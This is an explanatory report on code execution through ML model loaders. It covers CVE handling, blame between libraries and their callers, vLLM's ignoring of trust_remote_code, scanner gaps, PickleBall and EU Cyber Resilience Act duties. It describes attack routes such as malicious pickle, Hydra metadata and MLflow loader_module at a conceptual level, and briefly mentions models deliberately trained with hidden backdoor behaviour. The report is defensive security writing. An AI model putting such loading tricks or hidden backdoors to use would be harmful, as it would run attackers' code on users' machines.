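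Many databases copy a CVE record when it first appears and do not properly process its later rejection, although rejection should be simpler to handle because the record no longer describes a current vulnerability. Open WebUI, a chat interface project for language models, had 26 rejected CVEs by late October 2026. Its *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* (2026) reports that on 30 October, SentinelOne's database listed nine of them as active and five as rejected, and did not list the other twelve. Open WebUI had first contacted the company on 23 July and had received no answer through four channels.

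AI-written summaries make the problem worse. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* (2026) traces the errors to how databases store a withdrawal. The notice is often a sentence in the description, while the title, severity score, affected versions and estimated chance of exploitation remain in their own fields. A language model that summarises the whole entry therefore describes the vulnerability as current.

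One of the project's examples is CVE-2024-7959. The database BaseFortify marked it as rejected and reproduced the withdrawal notice, but the same page carried a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 and an AI-written executive summary explaining how an attacker could use the flaw. In another case, a summary on the site Vulners advised organisations to upgrade to a patched version, although Open WebUI says no such version existed because there had never been a defect. The summary also cited other databases as support. An error can spread this way when databases cite each other's outdated entries as confirmation.

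Open WebUI has an interest in the matter because these entries make its product look unsafe, but its examples are easy to check because the withdrawal notice and the faulty summary are both public. It last confirmed the BaseFortify entry on 30 October and the Vulners entry on 8 August, so either company may have corrected its page since.

Open WebUI proposes a remedy that takes little work. A program should read the record's state before it generates anything, and if the state is "rejected", it should produce either nothing or a plain statement of who rejected the record and when. The project also asks database operators to remove the severity score and affected versions from rejected records, and to store the state in a separate field that other programs can filter on.

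CNAs reject some records because they duplicate others, in which case the flaw is real but has a different number. A tool that silently drops a rejected record could leave users unaware of the flaw, so it should give the reason for the rejection and point to the surviving identifier if there is one. For a disputed record, the tool should keep the alert and show the objection beside it. A user who sees that the dispute over `numpy.load` concerns files from trusted sources can then check where the program's files come from.

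## Whose flaw it is when another program calls the loader

Most people use a model loader only through another program, such as a training tool or a server for language models, and may not know which library that program uses. Suppose a library's maintainers warn that their loader is unsafe for files from strangers, and a program passes it such files anyway. The maintainers can point to their warning, and the program's developers can reply that they used a standard function in the ordinary way.

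A CNA that sees a vulnerability here has to decide which product has it and whether the same mistake in ten programs counts as one vulnerability or ten.

### Rule 4.2.14

The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use the "functionality or specification of another Product". The number of identifiers depends on whether there is a secure way to use it:

- If there is a secure way, a CNA must assign an identifier to each program known to use the functionality insecurely.
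- If there is no secure way, a CNA must assign a single identifier.
- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate identifiers.

The rule makes sense if an identifier is supposed to lead to a fix. When a safe option exists, each program's developers have to start using it, and fixing one program does not fix the others. Without a safe option, only a change to the shared function or format will help.

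Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier, so a program that ships with its own copy of a flawed loader shares the loader's identifier. A program that carelessly calls a sound loader gets a separate identifier. A CNA also must not treat a program's routine update to a fixed library as a new vulnerability in that program.

### One library and three callers

A library might have one model-loading function that reads pickle files. A chat server, a photo tagger and a file converter might all use it to open models from a public hub.

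| Situation | Identifiers | Product at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The function has a working restricted mode, and none of the programs turns it on | 3 | Each program |
| Only the chat server turns the restricted mode on | 2 | The photo tagger and the converter |
| The function has no secure mode, and there is no other secure way to call it | 1 | The library |
| The CNA cannot tell whether a secure way exists | 3 (recommended) | Each program |
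| All three turn the restricted mode on, but a bug lets code through | 1 | The library |

A malicious file does the same harm in the first and third situations, although the first has three identifiers and the third has one. The last situation resembles the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's `weights_only`.

The rule counts only known cases, so a large number of identifiers may only mean that somebody searched thoroughly. If a researcher had examined just the chat server, the first situation would have produced one identifier, and users of the other two programs would have had no warning.

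The rule does not define "a secure way", and for plain pickle the number of identifiers depends on the definition. Python's developers could say that the secure way is to open only trusted files, and then every program that opens untrusted files needs its own identifier. But if a secure way has to make untrusted files safe to open, plain pickle has none, and a single identifier would cover every program that unpickles downloads. That identifier would be nearly useless, because no developer could resolve it and scanners would flag it almost everywhere.

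In practice, CNAs have assigned identifiers program by program. HiddenLayer lists one for Flair, a language-processing library that called PyTorch's loader with `weights_only` off, and another for Cleanlab, which opened a pickle file inside any data folder the user loaded. MindsDB, a program that connects AI models to databases, received four on one day in September 2024 because it unpickled uploaded models at several points.

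### Transformers4Rec

NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for building recommendation systems, is a fairly clear example of a caller whose flaw has its own CVE identifier. Girnus (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-23298* that the library's function for resuming training passed a checkpoint directly to `torch.load` without any safety setting. Girnus and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) team built a checkpoint that ran a command before any weights had loaded. Girnus warned that the danger was greatest in automated systems that load models without human review, often with high privileges.

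ZDI reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and the coordinated advisory came out 83 days later, on 13 August. NVIDIA replaced the plain call with its own loading function, which accepts only approved classes. Hugging Face declined that autumn to fix the similar flaw in Accelerate, although both flaws have identifiers.

It is hard to say whether PyTorch offered Transformers4Rec a secure way to load the file. In version 2.6.0 and later, PyTorch's new default should have made the same line of code refuse ZDI's checkpoint. On older versions, Transformers4Rec had omitted `weights_only=True`, which was a useful protection, though the TorchScript attack could defeat it. NVIDIA's developers could still have written their own list of approved classes, as they eventually did, so a separate identifier for the flaw in Transformers4Rec was reasonable.

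### NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

The three libraries that Unit 42 examined all passed a model's metadata to the same function in Hydra, the configuration library, and all three teams changed their code.

| Library | Change | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Checks each name in the metadata, and then what the name leads to | CVE-2025-23304 |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Accepts only listed modules | CVE-2026-22584 |
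| FlexTok (Apple and the Lausanne institute) | Uses a different parser, accepts only listed classes and warns users | None reported by Unit 42 |

NeMo's developers had to check twice because a name can start with a permitted library and still refer to code outside it. An attacker could start from a NeMo module and follow its imports to the functions that control the operating system. NeMo now imports whatever the name refers to and checks its type or true origin before calling it. Unit 42 believes the flaw had existed since at least 2020. In January 2026, it counted more than 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face. It had found no malicious files that used any of the three flaws.

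All three teams could have used Hydra securely by checking the names before calling it. Under the current rule, FlexTok should have a CVE identifier too. The only FlexTok models on the hub came from the Lausanne laboratory, which limits the likely harm, but people had downloaded them tens of thousands of times. A scanner that tracks only CVEs would not alert anyone still running the old code.

FlexTok's developers also added a warning that the library executes strings from model files as code and that users should load only trusted models. Unit 42 says that before its research, nothing indicated that any of the three libraries had to be used with such care. Their developers therefore could not argue that users had ignored a warning.

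### Then Hydra got an identifier

Hydra's maintainers first responded by documenting the danger and writing a blocklist of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found the blocklist easy to evade, though the maintainers had explicitly warned against relying on it alone. Hydra received its own CVE identifier on 21 August 2026, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-68508* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* covers versions before 1.3.4 and mentions model loaders among the programs that can expose their users to the flaw.

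The same function led to identifiers for two callers and later for the library, which does not fit neatly into either half of rule 4.2.14. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) even says that an attack requires another program to pass untrusted configuration to Hydra, which seems to support blaming the callers.

The extra identifier is still defensible because the two weaknesses have separate fixes, which is a normal reason to assign separate identifiers. NVIDIA fixed NeMo without waiting for a new version of Hydra, and a safer Hydra also helps programs whose developers never checked anything. But a scanner will now flag an old version of Hydra in every program that includes it, even one that reads only its own configuration files.

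The fix also leaves developers with a weaker excuse than the NeMo team had if they ignore Hydra's safeguards and pass it a stranger's metadata. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* describes version 1.3.4 as an improved blocklist and version 1.4 as the real fix, because 1.4 lets trusted code in the calling program list the functions it permits. Hydra documents a similar explicit permission for dangerous actions such as evaluating text as code.

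### MLflow

MLflow, the model-management tool, has a general format called PyFunc, in which models can include their own loading code. As HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) explains, the model's configuration file names a folder of code and the Python module that should load the model. MLflow puts that folder first in the list of places Python searches for modules, then imports the named module. Importing a module runs the statements in it, so an attacker's code runs before the model has loaded.

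HiddenLayer rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and says it affects every version since 0.0.1. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) shows that HiddenLayer, which found the flaw, also assigned the identifier. The record lists no fixed version.

MLflow's developers treat the behaviour as a feature for trusted models. In MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, they tell users to allow model code only for models from sources they trust. But MLflow allows it by default, which the developers say is for backward compatibility. Users who have never changed the setting therefore allow code from every model they load, whatever its source.

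Since version 3.18.0, users can set MLflow to refuse code that comes with a model. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) dates that version to 4 November, eight weeks after HiddenLayer's advisory. A connection is likely but unconfirmed, since the entry for the new setting does not mention the advisory. When this setting is on, the general PyFunc loader stops working, because every PyFunc model names the module that loads it. Users have to switch to the loaders for particular frameworks, such as the one for PyTorch.

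The same release fixed parts of MLflow that enforced the restrictions too late or not at all. MLflow's PyTorch loader, for example, had imported a module named by the model before checking whether pickle was allowed, and the import alone could run code.

MLflow also skips most of these checks on platforms run by Databricks, the company that created it, regardless of the user's settings. It does so because Databricks protects stored models from unauthorised changes. This is a good defence against an outsider who tampers with a stored model, but it does not help when an authorised employee downloads a malicious model and saves it there.

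PyTorch's loader for `.pt2` files, the subject of ez-lbz's report, reads parts of the file with unrestricted pickle. When the user has refused model code, MLflow checks that PyTorch's restricted interpreter would accept every part of the file before calling this loader. The check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later because older versions have known flaws. A calling program's developers can therefore make up for a loader's weakness, but only if they know about it.

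### Code that ran after the user refused it

Some calling programs have failed to apply a setting the user had chosen explicitly. In vLLM, three flaws within four months allowed a model's custom code to run even though the user had turned off `trust_remote_code`.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), published on 2 December, concerns the configuration for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. A model's settings can include a field with the location of its custom Python classes. vLLM downloaded the code from that location and ran it whether or not the user had allowed it. The next flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affected the step in which vLLM identifies the type of model. According to OSV, the code ran before the server handled any requests, so an attacker needed only a model that the server's operator would load, not access to the server.

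CVE-2026-27893, which appeared in March 2026, involved two of vLLM's model files. They had the switch permanently set to "on" when they loaded parts of a model through Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers correctly followed the setting it received, but vLLM had turned the switch on against the user's wishes.

The advisories all emphasise that the user had opted out. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) describes the last flaw as bypassing the user's "explicit" opt-out. Transformers' own recent flaws counted as vulnerabilities for the same reason.

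Under rule 4.2.14, the flaws clearly belong to vLLM, because it had a secure option: checking the setting before using Transformers to run anything. Still, three such mistakes in one program suggest that the Transformers functions are too easy to misuse. A check inside those functions, like the one Hugging Face added to Diffusers, would protect every caller.

vLLM has more CVE identifiers than separate flaws. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-4944 for a permanently enabled switch in two files of vLLM 0.14.1, and OSV lists the same two files for CVE-2026-27893. Both identifiers appear to describe the same mistake.

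Users of other programs had no chance to refuse. InstructLab, a tool for customising language models, always loaded models with the switch on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2522* (2026) rates this flaw 8.8 out of 10. According to HiddenLayer, anyone with permission to update a collection in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications, could make the server load a Hugging Face model of their choice with the switch on. An attacker could therefore consent to a risk that the server's owner bore. Consent to run a model's code should count only if it comes from someone entitled to take that risk for the machine.

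### The file, the loader or the caller

Whoever puts malicious code in a model is responsible for the attack, but a CVE identifier for the model file would rarely help. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that weights are static data and that code execution during loading comes from unsafe formats and flaws in frameworks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that its makers or attackers deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, because the flaw is then in the weights.

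The CVE rules are largely consistent with this view. They forbid CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though a CNA may assign an identifier when somebody has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious. A tampered copy of a popular model could arguably qualify. But an attacker can replace a deleted file with another malicious one, while a fix in the loader can stop all such files. NVIDIA has also acted consistently with its own argument by accepting identifiers for both NeMo and Transformers4Rec.

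However, NVIDIA is wrong to claim, in support of its position, that converting a model to a safe format or changing frameworks "removes the risk". Uni2TS and FlexTok loaded their weights only from safetensors files, and both could still run an attacker's code from the metadata. NVIDIA also treats frameworks and applications as one group, so its position doesn't help decide whether the flaw belongs to PyTorch or to a program that calls it.

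Maintainers of general-purpose libraries tend to blame the program that calls them. An application developer writing for the security company Tripwire had investigated three CVEs in under a year against libraries for unsafe deserialization, and each time agreed with the maintainers that the applications were at fault. The developer compared such reports to blaming a gearbox maker for including neutral when a driver forgets the parking brake.

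That argument works well for vLLM, which ignored the user's answer. It works less well for Hydra before 2026, because the function looked like a way to build a library's own classes and its documentation did not warn that it could run anything. It is fair to blame the calling program only for a danger that its developers knew about or should have known about.

The Tripwire developer also saw that researchers report the library anyway because they cannot find every careless application, and an identifier for the library reaches all of its users at once. But developers who use the library safely must then keep explaining that to customers whose scanners flag it. Some applications may even stay vulnerable, because their developers can get an exception for a disputed flaw that the library will never fix.

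Developers can also pass blame along until it reaches someone who cannot do anything about the flaw. Python's developers tell programmers to unpickle only trusted data, and those programmers may tell their own users the same about models. The developers of Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, take this approach in their security guidance. They equate loading a model with running code and apply the principle equally to PyTorch and scikit-learn. This is too broad now that PyTorch restricts loading by default and Skops offers a safer format for scikit-learn. A developer who accepts it might not look for the safer option.

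The cases suggest a more useful test. Before deciding where to send a report, a reporter can turn on the strictest protection the loader offers and open the same file again. If the protection stops the code, the calling program should have used it, and the report should go to that program's developers. If the code still runs, the library's maintainers should get the report first, because every program that relies on the protection is exposed.

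This test is hard to apply to MLflow because MLflow is both the loader and the program that most people use. Until November 2026 it had no setting that would have blocked HiddenLayer's model. It has one now, but the setting is off by default, so anyone who builds a service on MLflow and accepts models from customers has to find it and turn it on.

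## What users and manufacturers can do when the library is not fixed

A protective setting that is off by default, like MLflow's, helps only people who know they need it. The survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that many users of model loaders don't know they need such a setting.

### What users believe

The researchers recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. They did not tell them the study was about security, because they wanted to learn what people worry about without prompting. Sixty-two people finished the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three of those gave machine learning or AI as their main field, and nine gave security. Each person rated four short scripts for loading a shared model and explained any discomfort.

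| Script | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

If the options had not affected people's comfort, a shift as large as the one for Keras would occur by chance about three times in a billion, and one as large as PyTorch's about once in 185 times.

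With the protection off, both scripts can run any code the file contains, yet 44 people worried about this in the Keras script and only 28 in the PyTorch one. `safe_mode=False` apparently works as a warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. If `safe_mode` had a more modest name, fewer people would overrate the option, but fewer would also hesitate before turning it off.

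Four of the eight people who still worried about code execution with `safe_mode` on were security specialists. Of the 44 people from other fields, 40 did not mention it as a concern.

The researchers call the results indicative rather than representative. Each participant also saw both versions of a script, which may have drawn attention to the one setting that differed, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary work.

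When a project answers reports with a disclaimer in its security policy, the warning mainly reaches people who were already careful. The warning would probably help more if the loader displayed it when someone opened a risky file. PyTorch does this with its error message about unapproved types, although the message also includes instructions for switching the protection off.

Of the 53 people the researchers asked, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

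### What a "Safe" label means

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and shows the most severe verdict as the file's label. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Skops files, their attacks on Keras, and, for comparison, some ordinary Keras models. The table gives the verdicts of the two scanners made specifically for models.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the hub |
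|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file that names an ordinary Python function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras file that turns off safe mode | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.h5` | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, either format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras model without a Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue | Safe |
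| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
| Malicious pickle for the third Skops flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The hub's other two scanners, ClamAV (a general antivirus program) and Picklescan, caught none of the attacks. Picklescan relied on a file's extension to decide whether it was a pickle, so it skipped the malicious pickle, which had the extension `.skops`. It flagged the same file under more familiar extensions.

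The label is therefore hard to interpret. A file can be marked "safe" because no scanner understood its format, as happened with the two malicious Skops files. A file can also be marked "unsafe" because it contains a Lambda layer that does nothing, and JFrog's report even described such a layer as containing malicious code. A user who investigates a few of these warnings and finds nothing will probably start to ignore them. For unsupported formats, a label such as "not checked" would be more accurate and easy to add.

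The test dates from 2025, and the scanners may have been updated since then to detect these files. Protect AI's scanner caught the first Keras attack because the company had added a definition for it after the attack was published. But in 2026 all the hub's scanners missed the fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found, even though it used pickle or a format that can contain pickle, which scanners should be best at checking.

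### When a company relies on CVE records

Companies also use scanners that compare the names and versions of installed software with published vulnerability records, without inspecting model files. Any errors or gaps in those records limit what these scanners can detect.

A scanner that tracks only CVEs gives no alert for a flaw without a CVE identifier. A fix may exist, but nothing marks the new release as urgent, as with Keras's silent fix of January 2025. After a "won't fix" decision there may be no new release, and a company that uses the library will learn of the danger only if someone on its staff reads the researcher's account.

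When a CVE record lists no fixed version, upgrading the library does not clear the alert. A company has to replace the library, restrict how its programs use it, or record an exception and accept the risk. However, the record may omit a fix that exists. MITRE's entry for the 2026 Keras flaw did not list the fix in version 3.15.0, so a company that trusted the entry could have wrongly decided that upgrading would not help.

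A company can rely less on vulnerability records by searching its own code for risky calls. `weights_only=False`, `trust_remote_code=True` and `joblib.load` are easy to find, and each use is worth checking whether or not anyone has assigned it an identifier. The search will miss calls inside third-party libraries, where the vLLM flaws were.

Even a good record and a prompt fix leave many installations unprotected. In Digregorio and colleagues' three-week count of Keras downloads, the newly fixed version 3.9.0 ranked first, followed by the two versions from 2023, and no other 3.x version passed 500,000. Some of these downloads probably came from automated systems that repeatedly install the same preset version, so they do not equal numbers of users, but they do show that many programs still depend on old releases.

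### Files that hold only weights

Users can avoid much of the danger by choosing model files that contain no code. Hugging Face released the safetensors format for this purpose in September 2022, and Kellas and colleagues report that independent auditors have reviewed its security.

The format does not protect the code or configuration that comes with the weights, as the Uni2TS case showed.

Many models were also unavailable in a safe format when Kellas and colleagues last counted, in March 2025. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle, and so did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Other repositories offered both formats, often because the owner had converted the model and kept the old file. The conversion doesn't protect a program that still loads the pickle file. Makers of newer language models usually release them as safetensors,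 but people who adapt these models sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings.

PyTorch's `weights_only` loader is the obvious choice for a model that exists only as a pickle, but it can't load some of these models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15%) contained a model that the loader would reject with its standard list of approved names. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

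Some library developers turned off PyTorch's protection for all their users. Flair, which has a CVE identifier for this, did so because its models need names that PyTorch does not approve. Its developers put compatibility first, which left users to rely on scanners.

### Running the loader in isolation

A sandbox limits what a model file's code can reach, though it does not stop the code from running. A company might load each model in a separate virtual machine with no passwords, no network connection, limited memory and no access to other customers' data. TensorFlow and XGBoost both recommend some form of isolation for untrusted models, and Kaggle relies mainly on isolation to protect people who run models in its online notebooks. Software vendors also commit more firmly to some kinds of isolation than Google did to `safe_mode`. Microsoft, for example, lists the virtual machine among Windows'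 security boundaries.

The model may have to stay in the sandbox after it has loaded. In one of the 2026 Keras flaws, the attacker's code ran only when the victim used the model to make a prediction, so a company that loaded the model in a sandbox and then moved it to an ordinary server would have run the code on that server.

Another risk of moving the model out of the sandbox is that Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle, so the attack can come out with the finished model. It is safer to export only the weights, for example as safetensors, and rebuild the model outside with code from a trusted source.

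Malicious code in a model that runs inside a sandbox can still read the data the model processes, such as medical records, and falsify the results, even if it cannot send anything out. Isolation also takes more skill and effort than changing a setting, so it suits a company that accepts models from customers better than a student who wants to try one on a laptop.

### PickleBall: a policy for each library

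Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall for pickle models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. Instead of PyTorch's single standard list of approved names, it works out a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code before anyone opens a model:

1. The user tells PickleBall which class of model to expect, and the analysis starts with that class.
2. If the class has its own method for restoring an object, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and adds the types of the function's arguments to a queue.
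3. If it has no such method, PickleBall permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. PickleBall treats each class in the queue the same way until none remain.

This produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader. When a file contains a name that is not on the import list, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. This allows many models to load even though they contain unneeded details left over from training.

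The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Existing scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. They counted a benign model as a success only if it gave the same results as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Benign models loaded or passed (of 252) |
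|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner that checks the file | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer, a scanner that runs the file and watches it | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

A scanner's mistakes can let an attacker in, whereas a restricted loader mostly fails by refusing legitimate models. Those refusals can also weaken security, because a frustrated user or developer may turn the protection off, as Flair's developers did.

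PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader comes from four libraries, including Flair. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 models from these libraries, while PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 19 of 63 from the two YOLO image-recognition libraries, whose model files use inconsistent names for the same classes. With a fifth library, PickleBall rejected two models that PyTorch's loader accepted. PickleBall's overall loading rate of 79.8% is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will work with any particular library.

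The perfect score against malicious models should also be treated with caution, because nobody had written those models to defeat PickleBall. PickleBall controls which functions a file can call, but an attacker might still combine permitted functions or give them harmful arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack, but JFrog found one against Keras about a week after Keras restricted its loader to approved packages. PyTorch's restricted loader also had a memory flaw that involved only approved types.

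PickleBall is fast enough for everyday use. Building a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and loading a model took about 2% longer. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and somebody has to rebuild the policy when a library changes. Library developers are best placed to maintain the policy and could ship one with each release. If they refuse to fix a loader, a company could build the policy itself, as long as it trusts the library and the models are in pickle format.

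### What EU law requires of a manufacturer

All these measures are voluntary, but a company that sells software in the European Union will soon be legally required to deal with a vulnerable loader in its product. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties will apply from 11 December 2027.

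Article 13 makes no exception for a component whose maintainers refuse to fix it. The manufacturer must choose components carefully, including free ones, and must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

Suppose a company sells a photo tagger as a desktop program, and the maintainers of its model loader have closed a report as "won't fix". From December 2027 the company would have to take these steps:

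1. It assesses the risk, taking into account "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as the product's intended purpose. If customers are likely to try models from public hubs, the library's advice to open only trusted files does not settle the matter.
2. It tells the maintainers about the flaw, unless they already know.
3. It deals with the flaw in its own product. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) suggest disabling the affected function, replacing the component or writing a patch.
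4. If it writes a patch, it shares the code with the maintainers.

Maintainers who do not sell the library have no duty under the Act to accept the patch. If they refuse it, the company may have to maintain its own version of the loader for years.

Manufacturers do not have to patch every flaw. The FAQs, an unofficial document by Commission staff, give the example of a router that contains a flawed library function but never calls it. Its manufacturer may document the flaw without issuing a special update for it. By the same reasoning, a photo tagger that can load only the model supplied with it could probably keep an unrestricted loader for a while. If a serious flaw has no adequate remedy, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product, but according to the FAQs this should be exceptional and mainly concern hardware.

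The Act also requires products to have secure default settings. A company that sells a model loader as a separate product may therefore have to turn restricted loading on by default. It is not responsible if another manufacturer builds the loader into a product and turns the restriction off.

The Commission limited the duty to inform maintainers in guidance adopted on 27 July 2026, which is not legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. Without that limit, the duty could have added to the many duplicate reports. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer need not report a flaw to the maintainers if it can confirm that they know about it, and a published "won't fix" answer should be enough confirmation. If the manufacturer cannot confirm this, it should use the project's own reporting channel, particularly if early disclosure would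 increase the risk.

### The reporting duties already in force

Since September, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single website to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

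A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. A researcher's demonstration does not count. If the flaw is in a library, the manufacturer has to report it only when attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. From December 2027, the manufacturer will have to deal with the flaw even if it doesn't have to report it.

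Manufacturers must report severe incidents as well as exploited vulnerabilities. Severe incidents include those that lead to the "execution of malicious code" in the product or in a user's network. A malicious model that took over a customer's computer through the photo tagger could qualify, whatever the library's maintainers think of the loader. The company might therefore have to report the attack even if it argued that the pickle exploited no vulnerability because the loader worked as documented.

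The Act does not cover everyone who loads models. A service used only through a web browser is generally not a product under the Act, so an online model converter would normally fall outside it, though other EU security rules may apply. A university researcher who downloads a free library and a model from a hub may have no manufacturer to turn to.

### Open-source stewards

The Act does not treat free and open-source software as commercial unless its supplier makes money from it. Financial support from companies doesn't by itself change this, and neither do regular releases. Many maintainers of model loaders therefore won't have any of a manufacturer's duties.

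The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. The PyTorch Foundation seems to fit this description. An individual volunteer cannot be a steward, because a steward has to be a legal person, such as a company or foundation.

From 11 December 2027, Article 24 will require stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy that covers vulnerability handling, and to cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. ENISA says they will also have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from that date, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software.

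Stewards do not have a manufacturer's duty to fix a particular flaw, so their projects can continue to answer "won't fix". That answer will place a heavier burden on companies that build the library into products they sell in the EU. Each will have to find its own remedy, so they have a good reason to offer the maintainers a shared patch, or money to write one, before the report is closed.
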